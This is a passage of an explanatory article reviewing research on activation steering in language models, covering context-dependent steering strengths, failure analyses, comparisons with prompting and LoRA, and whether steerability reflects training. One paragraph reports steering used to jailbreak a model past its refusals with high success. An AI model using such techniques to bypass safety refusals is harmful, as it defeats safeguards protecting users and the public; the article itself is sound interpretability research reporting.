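These scores are also higher than one should expect from a single steering strength fixed in advance. For each concept, the steered model answers five questions at several strengths, and GPT-4o judges whether the answers reflect the concept. Only the best strength for each question counts toward the score.

### A strength that depends on the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength vary from token to token. Their method replaces h with

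h + (c·h + b)d

where d is the concept direction, found as before, and c and b are learned from ten example answers. The language model itself stays frozen. If c·h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at another, the method strengthens the concept at the first and weakens it at the second. Hsu and colleagues used this to make a model write a negative version of a text in one field of a structured answer and a positive version in the next. No fixed strength could do both.

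They tested 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step, translating and avoiding repetition, without telling the model what to do. Average accuracy with directions from recursive feature machines was as follows:

| Model | Fixed strength | Context-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 |

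The gain was largest for step-by-step reasoning (from 42% to 76%) and avoiding repetition (from 58.5% to 93.8%). Results hardly improved for positive tone and got worse for elaborate vocabulary.

On ten of the tasks, the method also beat LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a small set of extra weights, on every model except the smallest. The margin on Llama-3.1-8B was small, at 83.5% to 82.9%. LoRA was trained on only ten example answers, while the steering method also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find its direction, so the result may not hold when more example answers are available.

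Steering a model towards one task can badly damage its performance on another. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B to refuse toxic requests, the context-dependent method cut its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 92% to 4%. Steering with a fixed strength lowered its score by only 6 points on those questions, but by 61 points on translation.

### Where steering fails

Both follow-ups share authors with the original study, and tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations also changed behaviours unintentionally.

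*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by the model's activations. In the most common type, the prompt's activations pointed away from the concept direction. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the group of concepts. The paper proposes that the model doesn't encode the concept for these prompts, in which case a larger ε may not help. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model was so sensitive to small changes in its activations that steering had almost no consistent effect.

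A model may also recover while it is being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a maths question, and report that it could detect the irrelevant material and correct itself. They did not test steering towards harmful content, so it isn't known whether a model would resist that too.

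The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. *On representation steering* reports that steering methods did worse than simple prompting on the AxBench benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly disputes the benchmark's poor results for sparse autoencoders, finding that their features performed about as well as LoRA when properly selected and labelled. In a smaller test with ten goals and two Llama models, *Mind the coherence gap* found that a commercial steering tool made answers less coherent and still produced less of the target behaviour than a plain instruction did.

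Hsu and colleagues' own results also support this. Averaged over ten tasks, a plain instruction gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 86.3% for context-dependent steering and 64.0% for steering at a fixed strength. On the eleventh task, jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it normally refuses), the instruction scored only 13%, compared with 88% for context-dependent steering. Steering is therefore most useful for behaviour that a model has learned but won't show on request.

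### Does success show what training selected?

Successful steering does not confirm MIT News's description of the recursive feature machine as using a mathematical mechanism that neural networks "implicitly use to learn features". The neural feature ansatz relates a network's own weights to the slopes of its own output. In steering, the AGOP belongs to a separate predictor trained on the activations of a finished model, and that predictor could find a useful direction even if the ansatz were false. The difference of averages uses no AGOP, and it scored only about 4 points lower on the 512 concepts when both methods used the token chosen by attention.

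Steering also doesn't show that training favoured a feature. Suppose we treat the two cues in the cow and camel model as activations. The output for a cow on sand is −0.6. If we add 5 to the animal cue, whose weight is 0.2, the output rises by 1 to 0.4, and the model's answer changes to "cow". We have steered the model through the feature with the smaller weight. A large enough change to an activation can make up for a small weight, as long as the weight isn't zero.

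Steering can work even when the direction doesn't represent the concept, if the strength is adjusted to the context. Hsu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, where random directions scored 72.4%, compared with 86.5% for directions from recursive feature machines. Even changing a single neuron in each layer scored 64.0%. At a fixed strength, random directions scored only 32.0%, so the concept directions do contain information about the model. They were also much better for monitoring, averaging 96% accuracy across layers, compared with 66% for random directions. But successful steering is weak evidence about what a direction represents unless random directions fail at the same task.

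It is also unclear why a direction that detects a concept should steer it. Suppose English sentences have activations (t, 0), where t encodes the meaning and ranges from −10 to 10, and the Chinese translation of each sentence has activations (t + 3, 1). The second number alone distinguishes the languages, so (0, 1) is a perfect detector. Adding it to an English sentence's activations gives (t, 1), which is a Chinese sentence with a different meaning. A correct translation requires adding (3, 1). Beaglehole and colleagues make this point with a similar picture and call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question. They also write that it "remains mysterious" how such linear structures arise in training.

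### Predicting steerability from the training data

A real test would predict from the data, before training, which concepts will be steerable. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they used eight examples to approximate the model's step from subject to answer with a linear formula, then used the formula to edit the subject's activations. A successful edit would, for example, make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

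The share of successful edits correlated (0.82) with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text. Edits almost always worked once the average count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold was about the same early and late in training. A researcher could therefore count how often subjects and answers appear together in a new dataset and predict which kinds of fact will be editable.

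Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models with different counts, so the correlation might be due to something else that varies with frequency. Their result also concerns facts rather than moods or personas, and doesn't show which of two competing features a model will use.

Checkpoints saved during training can show when a concept becomes steerable. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered checkpoints of the CrystalCoder model towards six emotions. Steering towards anger began to work about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when asked. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded less. But they used the same steering strength and the same ten layers throughout, and Davarmanesh and colleagues'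 results show that a concept can seem unsteerable because the settings don't suit it.

Another approach is to build the directions into the model during training. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learns a direction for each concept and uses these directions to make its predictions, so nobody has to search for them afterwards. Some of the concepts come from labels that people supplied, and the model learns the others without labels. Only the concepts learned without labels might show what training would have selected if no labels had been supplied.

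To find out whether SGD selects the features, researchers would also have to vary the training method. They could train small language models on text in which two concepts help to predict the same words, and vary how often each concept appears. Before training, they would predict which concept will be easier to steer. They would then train copies with SGD, Adam and Muon, in small and large batches, until all reached the same loss, and measure how far the output moves for a given ε, with random directions as a control. If the same concept were easier to steer under every method, the data or the architecture would be the better explanation. If the order changed with the optimiser or the batch size, the training procedure would be part of the explanation.
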